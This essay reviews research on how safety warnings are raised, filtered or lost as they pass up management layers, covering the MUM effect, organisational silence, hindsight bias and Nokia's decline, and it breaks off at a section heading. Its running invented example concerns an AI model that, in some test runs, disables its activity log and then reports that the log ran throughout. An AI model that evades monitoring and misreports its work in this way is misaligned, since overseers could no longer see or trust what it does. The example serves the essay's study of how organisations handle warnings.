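# How risk concerns travel up management layers in fast-growing technical organisations

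## What must happen for a warning to reach someone who can act on it?

In a large organisation, the people who do the technical work seldom decide what happens to it. A tester who finds that a product behaves dangerously may have no power to hold it back, and the executive who does may never have seen the test. Researchers who study accidents have long asked what happens to a warning as it passes up through the managers in between, and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 made the question famous. It also arises at AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, where fast growth can put several new managers between a researcher and the chief executive.

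A concern, or warning, is a statement by someone in an organisation that something may cause serious harm. A layer is a level of management between the people doing the work and the top. A middle manager is anyone who receives reports from below and reports to a higher manager, from a team lead with five people to a vice-president with five hundred.

In an invented case, an evaluator at an AI lab tests new models for dangerous behaviour before release. Ten days before one release, she runs the new model 40 times on a routine server job while a log records everything it does. In 3 of those runs, the model switches off the log, finishes the job, and then reports that the log ran throughout. Above the evaluator are, in order, a team lead, the head of evaluations, a vice-president and the chief executive. Only the chief executive can delay the release.

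### The five steps

Before her result can change anything, five things have to happen:

1. Someone notices a danger.
2. She says so.
3. A manager passes it on (in this case three managers, one after another).
4. The decision-maker understands it.
5. The decision-maker acts.

Noticing a warning is hard because odd results are common and most of them come from broken test scripts. In her study of the attack on Pearl Harbor, Roberta Wohlstetter called the telling messages "signals" and the mass of routine traffic around them "noise" (recounted in Kern, Gustafson and Hansen, 2026, *Leveraging data science to investigate intelligence failures*). Engineers quantify the same problem, and *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* recommends judging a warning signal by its rates of false positives and false negatives. The evaluator would therefore want to know how often her test flags a harmless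 model. If she has never run it on one, a result of 3 in 40 is hard to interpret.

Then she has to tell someone. Voice means raising a concern or suggestion with someone who has the authority to act on it, so complaining to a colleague does not count. In *Employee Voice and Silence*, Morrison (2014) describes upward voice as input to someone in a higher position, and silence as withholding that input. Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, introduced the term "organisational silence" for the collective pattern in which many members of an organisation privately hold concerns and most of them keep quiet. The evaluator's team lead outranks her and can order more tests, so telling him is voice. But he cannot delay the release, so her warning still has to reach someone who can.

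For a warning to keep moving up, each manager on the route has to recognise that the matter is serious and say so to his boss. A manager who drops, delays or softens a concern before passing it up is filtering it. Softening need not involve a lie. "The model disabled its log and misreported it" can become "some anomalies in a logging test", and then "evaluations nearly complete, one item open", with every version defensible. *Organizational Disasters* (Choo, 2008) describes organisations in which people filter out or fail to recognise warning signals while problems build up towards a collapse. A manager can also amplify a concern by adding evidence, allies or urgency before passing it up. For example, the head of evaluations might repeat the test 400 times and bring the security team to the meeting. An escalation path is the agreed route by which an unresolved concern moves to people with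 more authority. It is meant to make the concern's progress depend less on whether the managers in between filter or amplify it.

A warning can also reach someone who does not understand it. *Voice is not enough* (Satterstrom, Vogus and colleagues, 2024) reviews why people in health care reject what frontline staff tell them. Receivers often did not understand the work or problems of other roles, and the professions lacked a shared language. Receivers also judged ideas infeasible because they did not know what other staff could do. Similarly, a chief executive who came up through sales may take "logging anomaly" to mean a minor software bug.

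Action also has to come in time. In *The Voice Cultivation Process*, Satterstrom, Kerrissey and DiBenigno followed one health-care team for 31 months and recorded 208 ideas that members voiced upwards. Those with authority rejected most of them immediately, but colleagues kept some alive, and 49 that had seemed dead eventually went into practice, 41 to 74 weeks after they were first proposed. Persistence over a year can't help someone who has only ten days. However, these ideas were suggestions for running a clinic better, and few were urgent, so the delays are weak evidence of how fast a hospital would respond to an emergency.

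### Three failures that look alike from outside

Suppose the company releases the model, and months later the model disables a customer's log during a job that goes badly wrong. Reporters ask why nobody warned the chief executive. At least three different sequences of events would fit these facts.

In one, the evaluator never voiced the concern. She was unsure of the result and did not want to be the person who held up the release. In another she told her team lead the same afternoon, and the warning died in his inbox or shrank to "one item open" by the time it reached the vice-president. In the last, the chief executive read her full memo, asked two questions and released the model anyway. (Had nobody noticed the behaviour at all, the fault would lie in the testing, and there would have been no warning to lose.)

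People confuse a failure to act on warnings with a failure to raise them, sometimes badly. After the scandal over patient care at Mid Staffordshire, an English hospital trust, the health secretary said he was mystified that doctors and nurses had not blown the whistle. The public inquiry later heard that staff had filed incident reports describing dangerously low staffing on 940 occasions in five years. A campaign urging nurses to speak up would not have addressed the problem, because staff were already reporting it.

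If the evaluator kept quiet, the lab has to change what she expects to happen when she speaks. *Employee Voice and Silence* (Morrison, 2022), the second review with that main title, reports evidence that speaking up depends most on whether people think it will have an effect, while holding back depends most on psychological safety, the sense that one can take a risk in front of others without suffering for it. This failure may therefore need two remedies. It is also the hardest of the three for senior managers to see, since managers may take silence for agreement (Morrison and Milliken, *Sounds of Silence*).

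If a manager dropped or softened the warning, encouraging the evaluator to speak up won't help, because she already did. The lab needs a way for her own words to reach senior leaders. It could require managers to attach the original finding to their summaries, set a deadline after which an unresolved concern automatically goes to the next level of management, or give her a route to someone above her manager.

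None of that would help if the chief executive had the memo and released the model anyway, because a new channel would only deliver the same memo again. A plainer explanation might improve the decision if the chief executive never understood the problem. A second opinion from someone with no stake in the release date might also help, as might a written reason for going ahead. Even a refusal has some value if it comes with reasons. Satterstrom and colleagues argue that it lets the person who spoke up learn from the answer and decide whether to stop, try something different or press on. Without a reply, she cannot tell whether the chief executive considered her warning or never saw it.

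These failures can also cause one another. In *They say they listen. But do they really listen?*, Creese, Byrne and Conway (2024) interviewed hospital doctors who described management as deaf to problems or in denial about them. Frontline staff who get that response, or none, often stop reporting. Evaluators at a lab may therefore be silent because managers lost or dismissed warnings two years earlier, and a survey about courage would not identify that cause.

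### Why overruling a warning can be right

The chief executive who read the memo and went ahead may or may not be the worst of the three cases, depending on what the memo said and how likely the danger was. Many warnings are mistaken, and some well-founded ones still do not justify the precaution.

A precaution that would prevent a harm is worth taking when its cost, *C*, is less than the probability of the harm, *p*, multiplied by the loss it would cause, *L*. This means that *p* must be greater than *C*/*L*. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, apply this kind of cost-loss analysis to the fable and find that the shepherd boy should have called out even at a 10% chance of a wolf. As many as 90% of his alarms could then be false, but the villagers lost patience when about 67% were. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, makes the same point about storm warnings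 by comparing them to fire insurance. If a house never burns down, that does not prove its owner was wrong to insure it.

Suppose an evaluator warns that a release could cause harm, and both she and the chief executive put the chance at 5%. If a delay would do a tenth as much damage as the harm, it is justified only when the chance is above 10%, so the chief executive is right to release. The evaluator was also right to speak, because a memo is far less disruptive than a delay and somebody above her might have known something that raised the odds. A healthy organisation will therefore overrule some of its warnings. If it never does, people are probably waiting until they are certain before they speak.

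The main disagreements are over the inputs. Nobody knows *p* for a new kind of model, and the people who estimate *C* may be the ones who would miss a deadline. Much of *L* may fall on outsiders, so an executive who counts only the company's own losses can calculate correctly and still reach a bad answer.

There are two counts of how often public warnings about health and the environment are wrong, and they seem to conflict. Allan Mazur revisited 31 controversies from 1948 to 1971, after science had had time to settle many of them. He judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 not, according to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book. Warnings that their sources or journalists had hyped were as likely to be true as the rest. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, examined 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation and agreed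 with the critics on only four. About a third of the cases turned out to be real risks, and in another third the science was still unsettled.

The two counts differ mostly because they define a false warning differently. Hansen and Tickner counted a false positive only where a regulator had acted and later evidence showed with high confidence that the risk was absent. They did not count scares that no regulator acted on, such as the supposed link between coffee and pancreatic cancer. Their result supports the view that authorities rarely take action that later proves baseless, but it does not show that baseless warnings are rare, and Mazur's 13 in 31 suggests they are not. Acting on a false warning can also do harm. One of Hansen and Tickner's four false positives was the American response to swine flu in 1976, which caused some deaths. Neither count covers warnings inside companies, where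 the rate of false warnings could be quite different.

### Hindsight and the missing records

Most of what the public knows about lost warnings comes from investigations of disasters, and that distorts the picture in two ways.

Hindsight bias is the belief that an event is more predictable once people know about it than it was before (Roese and Vohs, *Hindsight Bias*, 2012). In a typical experiment, two groups get the same account of a situation, but only one is told how it ended. Both groups estimate how likely that ending was, with the informed group trying to ignore what it knows. The difference between their estimates is the bias. Readers who knew about the later accident would probably see the evaluator's memo as an obvious warning, while readers who did not might see 37 clean runs and a possible bug. The bias is stronger when the outcome is easy to explain as a chain of causes, and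 accident reports usually contain such an explanation.

In *Hindsight bias*, Fischhoff, who devised such experiments in the 1970s, traces the idea to Wohlstetter's account of how people blamed the naval commander at Pearl Harbor for missing signals buried in noise. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's original study, with 890 participants and an effect of 0.6 standard deviations, and two later failures. The general finding rests on more than that one study (Roese and Vohs count over 800 papers on the subject), but the size of the effect in any particular inquiry is uncertain.

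A related error is outcome bias, in which people rate the same decision more favourably after a success than after a failure. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the classic experiment on this bias, which had used only 20 people. Investigators know the danger, and the 1989 report on the Clapham Junction rail accident, quoted in *Improving learning through interactive case studies*, refers to the "misleading light of hindsight".

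The other distortion is in which cases anyone examines at all. The evaluator's warning could end in four ways:

| | The danger was real | The danger was not real |
|---|---|---|
| The chief executive heeded the warning | No accident, and the warning may look mistaken | A needless delay, which few people write up |
| The chief executive overruled the warning | An accident, and investigators collect every document | No accident, and people forget the warning |

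Only one of the four reliably leaves a detailed record. The first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* contained only warnings that authorities had failed to act on. Hansen and Tickner say that its editors asked industry for examples of the opposite and received no suitable ones. Surfing Complexity's *The perils of outcome-based analysis* (2024) compares studying incidents to studying a lottery that everyone at a company has to enter each week, hoping to lose. Analysts examine how the winners picked their numbers and warn everyone else against those methods, without checking how the losers picked theirs.

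After a tank explodes, people look for earlier near misses and almost always find some. In *Warning, or False Alarm* (The Synergist, 2015), Peter Sandman asks whether that tank had more near misses than the tanks that never exploded. Kern and colleagues tried a similar comparison on declassified US State Department cables from the 1970s. They used software to look for unusual messages and shifts in the overall pattern before the Iranian Revolution and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, both of which surprised Washington. Neither the unusual messages nor the shifts were consistently more common before these failures than in earlier, quieter years. Unusual wording is only a rough stand-in for a warning, and the researchers doubt that intelligence work divides cleanly into successes and failures. Even so, the study is evidence against the common assumption that clear signs are always there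 beforehand for anyone who looks.

Disaster reports are still good evidence of how a warning can get lost, since they often preserve who told whom and in what words, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens. Roese and Vohs argue that it is fair to use what people learn from an outcome to plan the next decision, but unfair to use it to judge what someone should have known at the time. After an accident, the lab in the example could reasonably change its logging test the next morning. Before blaming the chief executive, it would need to know how many earlier releases had come with an equally worrying memo and turned out fine.

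## Why do people who see a problem keep quiet?

A warning that nobody gives leaves no record for an inquiry to examine, so researchers study silence with staged experiments, interviews and questionnaires. Most of their results concern everyday matters, such as a failed exam or a lazy colleague.

### Reluctance to pass on bad news

In 1970 Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser recruited people for what looked like a comparison of deodorants. While each participant worked, an experimenter came in with a message for someone called Glenn Lester, who was to call home at once for either very good or very bad news. The experimenters left, and an actor playing Lester walked in. Of the 36 participants, 35 told him that he had a message. *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) reports that 82% also told him when the news was good, but only 26% did when it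 was bad, even after he asked whether they knew anything else. The gap was very large, though the groups were small. Rosen and Tesser called this the MUM effect, for keeping "mum about undesirable messages". According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, they had set up the experiment so that participants had no obvious reward or punishment to expect.

In a 1972 follow-up, participants learned that good or bad news was coming for one of two people they had met in a waiting room. When the person the news didn't concern came back first, 85% told him whether it was good or bad. When the person it did concern came back first, everyone passed on good news but only half passed on bad news. The evaluator may likewise find it easy to tell friends at lunch about the model that switched off its log, but hard to tell the vice-president whose release the finding threatens.

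The two main explanations for this reluctance are that people want to protect their own image and that they don't want to distress the listener. The experimental evidence is mixed. Charles Bond and Evan Anderson had participants give people their test results. Participants who thought the test-taker could see them through a mirror were slower to give bad results than good ones, while those who thought they were out of sight were equally quick with both, which suggests that people are protecting their image. In *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, Dibble (2017) asked students to imagine that they had glimpsed a close friend's exam score. Among the 309 whose answers he analysed, reluctance was associated mostly with fear of distressing the friend and only slightly with fear of blame. But Dibble measured how reluctant people said they felt, whereas Bond and Anderson timed what they did. Most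 people also worry more about what their boss thinks of them than about what a close friend does.

People who fear being blamed for reporting a problem have some reason to. The Psychologist describes an experiment in which one research assistant drew a number that decided whether the participant won $2, and a second assistant only read it out. Participants who lost liked the second assistant less than winners did.

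Surveys inside organisations also find that employees are reluctant to speak openly to their bosses. Janet Fulk and Sirish Mani questioned more than 300 clerical and managerial employees of a public utility and found that they distorted upward messages less when they trusted their supervisor, and more when their own roles were unclear. In *Can we talk?* (2021), Scrimpshire, Lensges and colleagues surveyed staff of a large health-care organisation over three weeks. Staff who felt empowered were less likely to withhold information or word it vaguely, particularly where there was little fixation on the bottom line. Neither survey can establish cause, since people who already speak freely may come to trust their supervisors more.

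People who do object may also give a safer reason than their real one. Bisel and Kramer (2014), in *Denying What Workers Believe Are Unethical Workplace Requests*, had 234 working adults respond to a request they privately thought unethical. The participants tended to refuse by citing company policy. The evaluator might similarly say that a checklist is incomplete when she is really worried that the model misreported its own behaviour.

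### How a whole workforce learns to keep quiet

Morrison and Milliken trace the silence of hundreds of people in one company about the same problem to top management, since individual awkwardness does not explain silence on that scale. Their theory begins with managers who feel threatened by criticism and find it less credible when it comes from subordinates. Many of these managers also believe, though they rarely say so, that staff are self-interested and untrustworthy, that top management knows best, and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organisation.

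Managers who think this way have little reason to ask staff for their views. They keep decisions to themselves and set up few channels for feedback. When someone objects to a plan, they attribute it to fear of change, and they may show annoyance.

Employees then work out together what all this means, often from second-hand stories. Someone disagrees in a meeting and later misses a promotion, and colleagues connect the two events whether or not they were related. A few suggestions go unanswered, and people conclude that managers ignore all suggestions. Employees come to share a belief that speaking up is dangerous, useless, or both. Those who feel shut out may also become less committed, which seems to confirm the managers' low opinion of them.

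In Morrison and Milliken's theory, staff can be wrong about the danger of speaking up. They may expect to be punished for a warning even if the chief executive has never punished anyone for one. Morrison and Milliken assembled the theory from earlier research and did not test it as a whole.

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees from fields including consulting, finance and pharmaceuticals. Of these, 34 (85%) had at some time felt unable to tell their bosses about an issue they thought important. The most common issue was the competence or performance of a colleague or boss, followed by problems in how the organisation worked. One man at a non-profit said, "When there are holes in the research process, we generally don't say anything."

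The interviewees could give more than one reason:

| What they feared or believed | Share of the 40 |
|---|---|
| Others would label them or think badly of them | 30% |
| It would damage a relationship | 27.5% |
| It would make no difference | 25% |
| They would suffer retaliation, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% |
| It would upset or harm someone else | 20% |

Dismissal and lost promotion ranked fairly low among the interviewees' fears. They worried more about becoming known as troublemakers, because people with that label lose credibility, then their colleagues' cooperation, and eventually the ability to do their jobs well. A promise that nobody will lose their job for raising a concern does not address most of these fears.

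The 85% figure counts people who had kept quiet at least once, so it would include someone who withheld one complaint in four years and raised fifty others. About half of the interviewees said they were generally comfortable speaking up. The interviewees all came from part-time MBA classes and were fairly young. Milliken and colleagues suspect that such students would under-report silence because they like to think of themselves as people who speak their minds.

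### Fear and futility

People may keep quiet because they expect to be punished or because they expect to be ignored, and an outsider can't tell which. In *Distinguishing voice and silence at work*, Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021) separated the two motives by combining the results of earlier studies, and then followed employees for six months. They proposed that people speak up because they hope to achieve something and hold back to avoid harm to themselves.

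The meta-analysis covered 162 papers. Psych Safety's summary of the paper gives the breakdown:

- Of the variation in voice that the predictors explained, the belief that speaking up has an effect accounted for 67% and psychological safety for 28%.
- For silence the order was reversed, with 85% for psychological safety and 11% for expected effect.

These are shares of the explained variation only; much of the difference between people remains unexplained. The six-month study found the same pattern, in that people's beliefs about whether speaking up was safe and would make a difference predicted their later behaviour, but their behaviour did not predict their later beliefs. *When is silence golden?*, a separate meta-analysis, also found that psychological safety accounted for much of the explained variation in silence.

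Someone who raises ten concerns in a year may also withhold five others. Sherf and colleagues found that people who spoke up more withheld only slightly less (a correlation of −0.15). An AI lab that counted the concerns its staff raised would therefore learn little about how many they withheld.

The sense that speaking up is futile seems to depend partly on how powerful people feel. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* reports that a laboratory experiment and two surveys by Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan found that feeling powerless was an important cause of silence. Measurable status may matter less. *Debunking Four Myths about Employee Silence* reports that James Detert, Ethan Burris and David Harrison surveyed 439 full-time employees and found no difference in withholding by gender, education or income. This is some evidence against assuming that well-paid researchers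 with doctorates will speak up.

Research on fear owes much to Amy Edmondson, who studied hospital nursing teams in the 1990s. Nurses in the best teams felt able to talk about medical errors, while those in less effective teams kept quiet about errors they saw. Edmondson calls this feeling of being able to speak up psychological safety. In HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety*, she argues that it is compatible with demanding standards, and that high standards without it make people anxious and lead them to hide problems. She also cites research by Enno Siemsen and colleagues in American manufacturing and service companies, where psychological safety helped people speak up even when they lacked confidence in what they knew. The evaluator with 3 bad runs out of 40 has reason to lack that confidence, because she doesn't know how often her test misfires.

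*Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice* pooled 84 studies of 34,975 people and found more burnout among those who kept quiet more or spoke up less. Keeping quiet may contribute to burnout, or burnout may make people less willing to speak up. If burnout does even partly explain the silence, the weeks before a release, when staff are likely to be exhausted, are a bad time to rely on them to volunteer their doubts.

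### Unspoken rules

Some people keep quiet without weighing up either danger or futility. Detert and Edmondson interviewed more than 230 employees of a large high-tech multinational about times when they had and had not spoken up. Many had held back suggestions that would have helped the company, as well as bad news. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, concluded that people follow rules that they take for granted and seldom examine. In plain words, the five rules they identified are:

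- People who created a process will take offence if you criticise it.
- Don't raise a problem without solid data or a solution.
- Don't speak up in front of your boss's superiors.
- Don't embarrass your boss in public, and warn him first.
- Speaking up will hurt your career.

These rules can feel like good manners. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* reports the two researchers' finding that speaking up sometimes seems out of place rather than frightening. The second rule could easily stop the evaluator from speaking up. She has neither an explanation for her result nor a fix, and she may think it professional to wait until she has both, but the model could be on sale by then.

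After the interviews, Detert and Edmondson ran three more studies using surveys. They found that the rules helped to predict silence even after allowing for other known causes. They thought that people learn such rules early, from parents, teachers and coaches. Knoll, Neves and colleagues, in *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate*, argue that people also learn them at work. Among 696 employees in 129 teams and 67 organisations, members of the same team or organisation tended to share the rules. Shared rules also helped to explain people's motives for silence, even after accounting for the general climate and the manager's openness. A team's rules were related to how open its manager was, but the study did not follow teams over time, so it can't establish that a more open manager would change them.

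Most of this evidence comes from employees describing themselves, which is hard to avoid because a supervisor can report what people said but can't know what they kept back.

### When everyone already knows

Of the 34 people in the interview study who had kept quiet, 26 said that colleagues knew about the same issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. Hussain, Shu and colleagues (2019) found in *The voice bystander effect* that a problem can take longer to reach the top when many people know about it, because each person assumes that somebody else will speak.

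Maryland Smith's *The Science of Open Secrets at Work* (2019) summarises three studies of why people keep quiet about problems. In a survey of 132 employees and their managers at a Fortune 500 electronics company, employees were less willing to speak up about problems they thought their colleagues also knew about. Experiments with 163 undergraduates and 440 working adults supported this finding. In all three studies, the effect remained after the researchers allowed for whether people thought speaking up was safe and would help. Believing that others already know is therefore a separate cause of silence, and it could persist even if a company reduced employees' fear and sense of futility.

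The researchers expected the effect to be strongest where colleagues had good relationships with managers, because each person could assume that someone better placed would raise the problem. People on a friendly, open team can therefore also keep quiet. Together with the waiting-room experiment, this suggests how an open secret might form at a lab. The evaluator tells her friends, who are easy to tell, and they tell theirs. Within a week sixty people know that the model switched off its log, and each has a little less reason to tell the vice-president.

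### Do people speak up when the danger is serious?

It is unclear whether people who stay silent about a lazy colleague would speak up if lives were at stake. Experiments cannot put participants in real danger to test this, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

In *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, researchers left postcards on public transport in five European cities, as if someone had lost them. Except in Madrid, people who found the cards returned more with good news than with bad, but only when the message was important. Higher stakes seem to have increased the reluctance to pass on bad news. Some of the people Milliken and colleagues interviewed had also kept quiet about serious matters, 20% about ethics or fairness and 17.5% about harassment or abuse.

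However, reporting dangers is the evaluator's job, whereas a stranger who picks up a postcard has no duty to post it. Head and colleagues had students play middle managers who were explicitly told to pass budget decisions down to their staff. The students chose to deliver bad news in a face-to-face meeting more often than by memo or telephone, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The comparison with warning a boss is loose, because the students were passing someone else's decision downwards. But the nurses at Mid Staffordshire, who filed hundreds of reports about dangerous staffing, also had a form to fill in and a recognised duty to use it.

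A clear duty probably helps most when the danger is also clear. If all 40 runs had gone wrong, the evaluator would have had little to decide. Because only 3 did, she first has to judge whether she has found anything to report, and any of the motives described in this research could influence that judgment.

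## What do middle managers do with the warnings they receive?

Once the evaluator has told her team lead that the model switched off its log in 3 of 40 runs, he can pass the finding up as she gave it, filter it, amplify it, or look into it himself and decide that there is nothing to pass on. The head of evaluations and the vice-president then face the same choice. Most research on this choice concerns ordinary information or suggestions for improvement, and only some concerns bad news.

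### How much gets through

In the 1970s, researchers measured filtering by giving people roles and information, then counting how much of the information they passed to a supervisor. *Upward communication filtering in the project management environment* (Barndt, 1981) brings together two such studies. In a 1977 thesis for the US Air Force's Institute of Technology, David Boyles and Harvey Wicker had participants act out roles in research and development projects. Charles O'Reilly and Karlene Roberts (1974) had participants play managers in a personnel department. In both studies, independent judges had marked the important items beforehand.

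| | Boyles and Wicker, first experiment | Boyles and Wicker, second experiment | O'Reilly and Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all items passed up | 54% | 65% | 73% |
| Share of important items passed up | 63% | 77% | 72% |

Supervisors therefore missed between 23% and 37% of what they needed to know. Barndt points out that the low totals in the first row are not a concern in themselves, because a supervisor doesn't want to hear everything. Boyles and Wicker's participants were somewhat selective, as their figures imply that they reported only about a third of the unimportant items. O'Reilly and Roberts's participants reported important items no more often than the rest, so their filtering gave the supervisor less to read but did not pick out what mattered. All the participants were role-playing, and the percentages may be quite different where jobs are at stake.

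Other early researchers studied who filters most. William Read found in 1962 that people who were keener on promotion communicated less accurately with their bosses. John Athanassiades (1973) found more distortion among ambitious or insecure people, and less among those with more freedom in how they did their work. Two later studies concluded that ambition mattered little. The findings on trust in the boss are more consistent, with all four studies Barndt cites on the subject linking it strongly to more open or accurate reporting. But O'Reilly found that even people who trusted their boss were biased against passing on unfavourable information.

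Senior managers may not notice what they are missing. Tourish and Robson (2003), in *Critical upward feedback in organisations*, surveyed 146 staff of a health-care organisation and held interviews and focus groups. Staff gave senior managers little informal feedback, and the feedback they did give was more positive than their real opinions. The senior managers overestimated how much feedback they received and would not consider that it might be distorted.

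### Do more superiors make a manager pass up more or less?

In 1986 the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz modelled a hierarchy as a series of people who must each approve a proposal before it goes ahead. Everyone in the series wants the organisation to do well, but sometimes rejects good proposals or approves bad ones. If a middle manager approves a bad proposal, somebody above him will probably catch the error, but nobody above him will ever see a good proposal that he rejects. He should therefore send more proposals up when there are more superiors to recheck his decisions.

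Organisational psychologists predict that middle managers will tend to hold warnings back. They argue that managers who pass a warning up have to spend time answering questions about it and may be criticised if it proves groundless. Managers with more superiors above them also have less control over the outcome, and people who feel they have no control tend to withdraw.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how both could be right. Suppose a manager values a real warning that leads to action at 100 points, and counts a needless delay as a loss of 20. Each superior lets through 80% of real warnings and 30% of false ones, so two superiors in a row let through 64% and 9%. Let *p* be the chance that the warning is real, *q* and *r* the shares of real and false warnings that get through, and *k* the personal cost of forwarding one. He should forward the warning when

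100*pq* > 20(1 − *p*)*r* + *k*

Solving for *p* gives the lowest chance at which forwarding is worth his while:

| Personal cost of forwarding | One superior | Two superiors |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% | 3% |
| 30 points | 42% | 48% |

When a middle manager loses nothing by forwarding a warning, having a second superior makes him more willing to forward it, because false alarms rarely get past two people. But if he loses 30 points by forwarding it, a second superior makes him less willing, because his effort is more often wasted. The economists and the psychologists disagree mainly about how large this loss, *k*, is.

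Reitzig and Maciejovsky (2015), in *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm*, tested the two predictions in a European consumer-goods company with about 50,000 employees. From 2006 to 2008, staff could submit ideas for improving its products and processes through a website, usually in about 50 words. A middle manager then decided whether to keep an idea for local use, pass it to superiors for use across the business, do both, or reject it, and nobody rechecked the rejections.

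Reitzig and Maciejovsky analysed 9,765 ideas at one company and found that managers in business units with steeper hierarchies passed fewer of them to their superiors. One extra manager at a unit's second-highest level was associated with roughly 10% fewer ideas being passed up. Decisions on ideas for local use, which no superior would review, did not follow the same pattern, so the managers in steep units were not simply harsher judges. The researchers allowed for the size of each unit, the type of idea and the manager's age and experience, but the company had only three main business units, and another difference between them could still explain the result.

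They then ran an experiment to find out why managers might hold ideas back. Sixty students each played an employee with one or two computer-simulated superiors. In every round, a student saw ten ideas of uncertain quality, five of them good, and had enough money for precise checks on six before deciding which to send upward. The students shared in the company's profits, which fell whenever it missed a good idea or adopted a bad one. All the students played 20 rounds this way, then another 20 in one of three conditions.

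| Condition | Extra cost to the student | Ideas passed up per round | Effect of a second superior, compared with the basic condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | 5.68 | – |
| Fear of criticism | A fine of 400 units for passing up a bad idea | 5.43 | 0.2 fewer ideas |
| Lack of control | A fee of 200 units for every idea passed up | 4.40 | 2.2 fewer ideas |

In the basic condition, adding a second superior made students send slightly more ideas upward, as Sah and Stiglitz would predict, but the difference could easily be due to chance. An earlier pilot with engineering and science students found a clear increase. The fee reversed the effect, while the fine had much less influence. Reitzig and Maciejovsky conclude that lack of control is by far the stronger reason for holding ideas back.

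That conclusion depends heavily on how they represented the two motives. The "lack of control" condition charged students a fee, which stood for the time a manager spends answering questions from above, rather than taking away their control. Students could avoid many of the fines by checking ideas first, but they could avoid the fee only by passing fewer ideas up. Reitzig and Maciejovsky also deliberately set the fines and the fee at levels that made it more profitable to pass fewer ideas up in the steeper hierarchy. The experiment shows that people respond to such deterrents, but not how strong they are in a real company. Losing a few euros is also a poor substitute for a manager's fear of angering a vice-president.

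Ideas are also less threatening than warnings. A suggestion for better packaging threatens nobody, but the evaluator's finding could delay a release and perhaps damage the reputation of whoever trained the model. Fear could therefore matter much more for warnings than it did for these students. But a manager who thinks people could get hurt has a stronger reason to pass a warning up, if only to protect himself later.

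The finding about inconvenience probably does carry over. If a team lead has to fill in a long form and attend two review meetings for every concern he sends to the vice-president, he will send fewer, however friendly the vice-president is.

### Managers who would rather not know

Some managers discourage concerns before hearing any. In one assessment of about 30 supervisor behaviours, the least frequent was asking staff for feedback on the supervisor's own actions, according to NYU Stern's *How leaders can balance confidence and humility*.

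*Managing to Stay in the Dark* (Fast, Burris and Bartel, 2014) attributes part of this reluctance to insecurity. People expect managers to be more competent than their staff, and managers who doubt their own competence may take a suggestion as evidence against them. The first study surveyed 41 managers and 148 of their staff at a multinational oil company. The Psychologist reports that the managers with the least confidence in their abilities, who arguably had the most to gain from other people's ideas, were the least likely to listen to and act on them. A second study also supported the explanation.

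Elad Sherf, Subra Tangirala and Vijaya Venkataramani offered a more sympathetic explanation in 2019, arguing that managers stop asking for concerns when they lack the authority to act on them or when their jobs force them to concentrate on the short term. Asking raises expectations, and a manager who can't meet them may prefer not to ask. A researcher who became a team lead three months ago and has a release in ten days could easily be insecure and short of both authority and time.

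Managers may also listen to some people more than others. *Upward Mobility, the Cleft Habitus, and Speaking Up* reports that people who had risen from a lower social class were likely to speak up, but that managers were more inclined to ask for input from people who had always belonged to a higher class.

### Fear at two levels in Nokia

Nokia made about half of the world's smartphones in 2007 and about a third in 2010. By then it had failed to produce a convincing rival to Apple's iPhone, and Microsoft bought its phone business in 2013. For *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*, Vuori and Huy (2016) carried out 76 interviews with top managers, middle managers, engineers and outside experts to find out what had gone wrong.

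Nokia's top managers were afraid of Apple, Google and their own investors. They demanded touch-screen phones quickly and favoured people who promised to deliver them. They also played down the danger, because admitting that Symbian, Nokia's ageing operating system, was inferior might have hurt sales and morale. Middle managers therefore worried little about competitors, but they were afraid of their bosses and one another. Interviewees described a chairman who shouted at people in front of colleagues, and reorganisations in which staff had to reapply for their jobs. One senior software manager said that he lost responsibilities after objecting to an impossible schedule, because somebody else was always willing to accept it.

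Middle managers had several ways of hiding bad news. One recalled a supervisor telling staff to move the points on a chart so that progress looked better. Another said his unit kept quiet about a delay it expected, hoping a different unit would have to announce one first. A top manager remembered that phones that came out one or two years late had always been described as "one or two months" away. Because the phone always seemed about to be ready, nobody started improvements that would have taken six months.

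Vuori and Huy add that few people at the top knew enough about software to see through such reports. They compare Nokia with Apple under Steve Jobs, who also feared competitors and frightened his managers. Jobs worked closely on the iPhone himself, so his staff could not easily mislead him. If the comparison is fair, fear does the most damage when the people at the top can't check what they are told. A chief executive who can read the evaluator's logs depends less on the honesty of three managers.

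All of the interviews took place after Nokia had lost, so hindsight may have coloured the answers, and it is more comfortable to say you were afraid than to admit you were wrong. Vuori and Huy tried to allow for this by asking people at different levels about the same events and checking their answers against reports, e-mails and notes, some of them from the time. When they showed their account to 23 of the people they had interviewed, 21 agreed with it. They also sent a summary to 331 managers. Of the 37 who replied, 34 confirmed the main findings, but the views of the other 294 are unknown. Vuori and Huy do not argue that fear was the only cause of Nokia's decline. Still, the interviews are better evidence of how fear affects managers with careers to lose than the students' fines are.

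The fear may have been reversible. Aalto University's *Nokia had to weed out a culture of fear* describes a follow-up study in which a new board, appointed in 2012, built trust and got top managers to express opinions they had been suppressing.

### How managers amplify a warning

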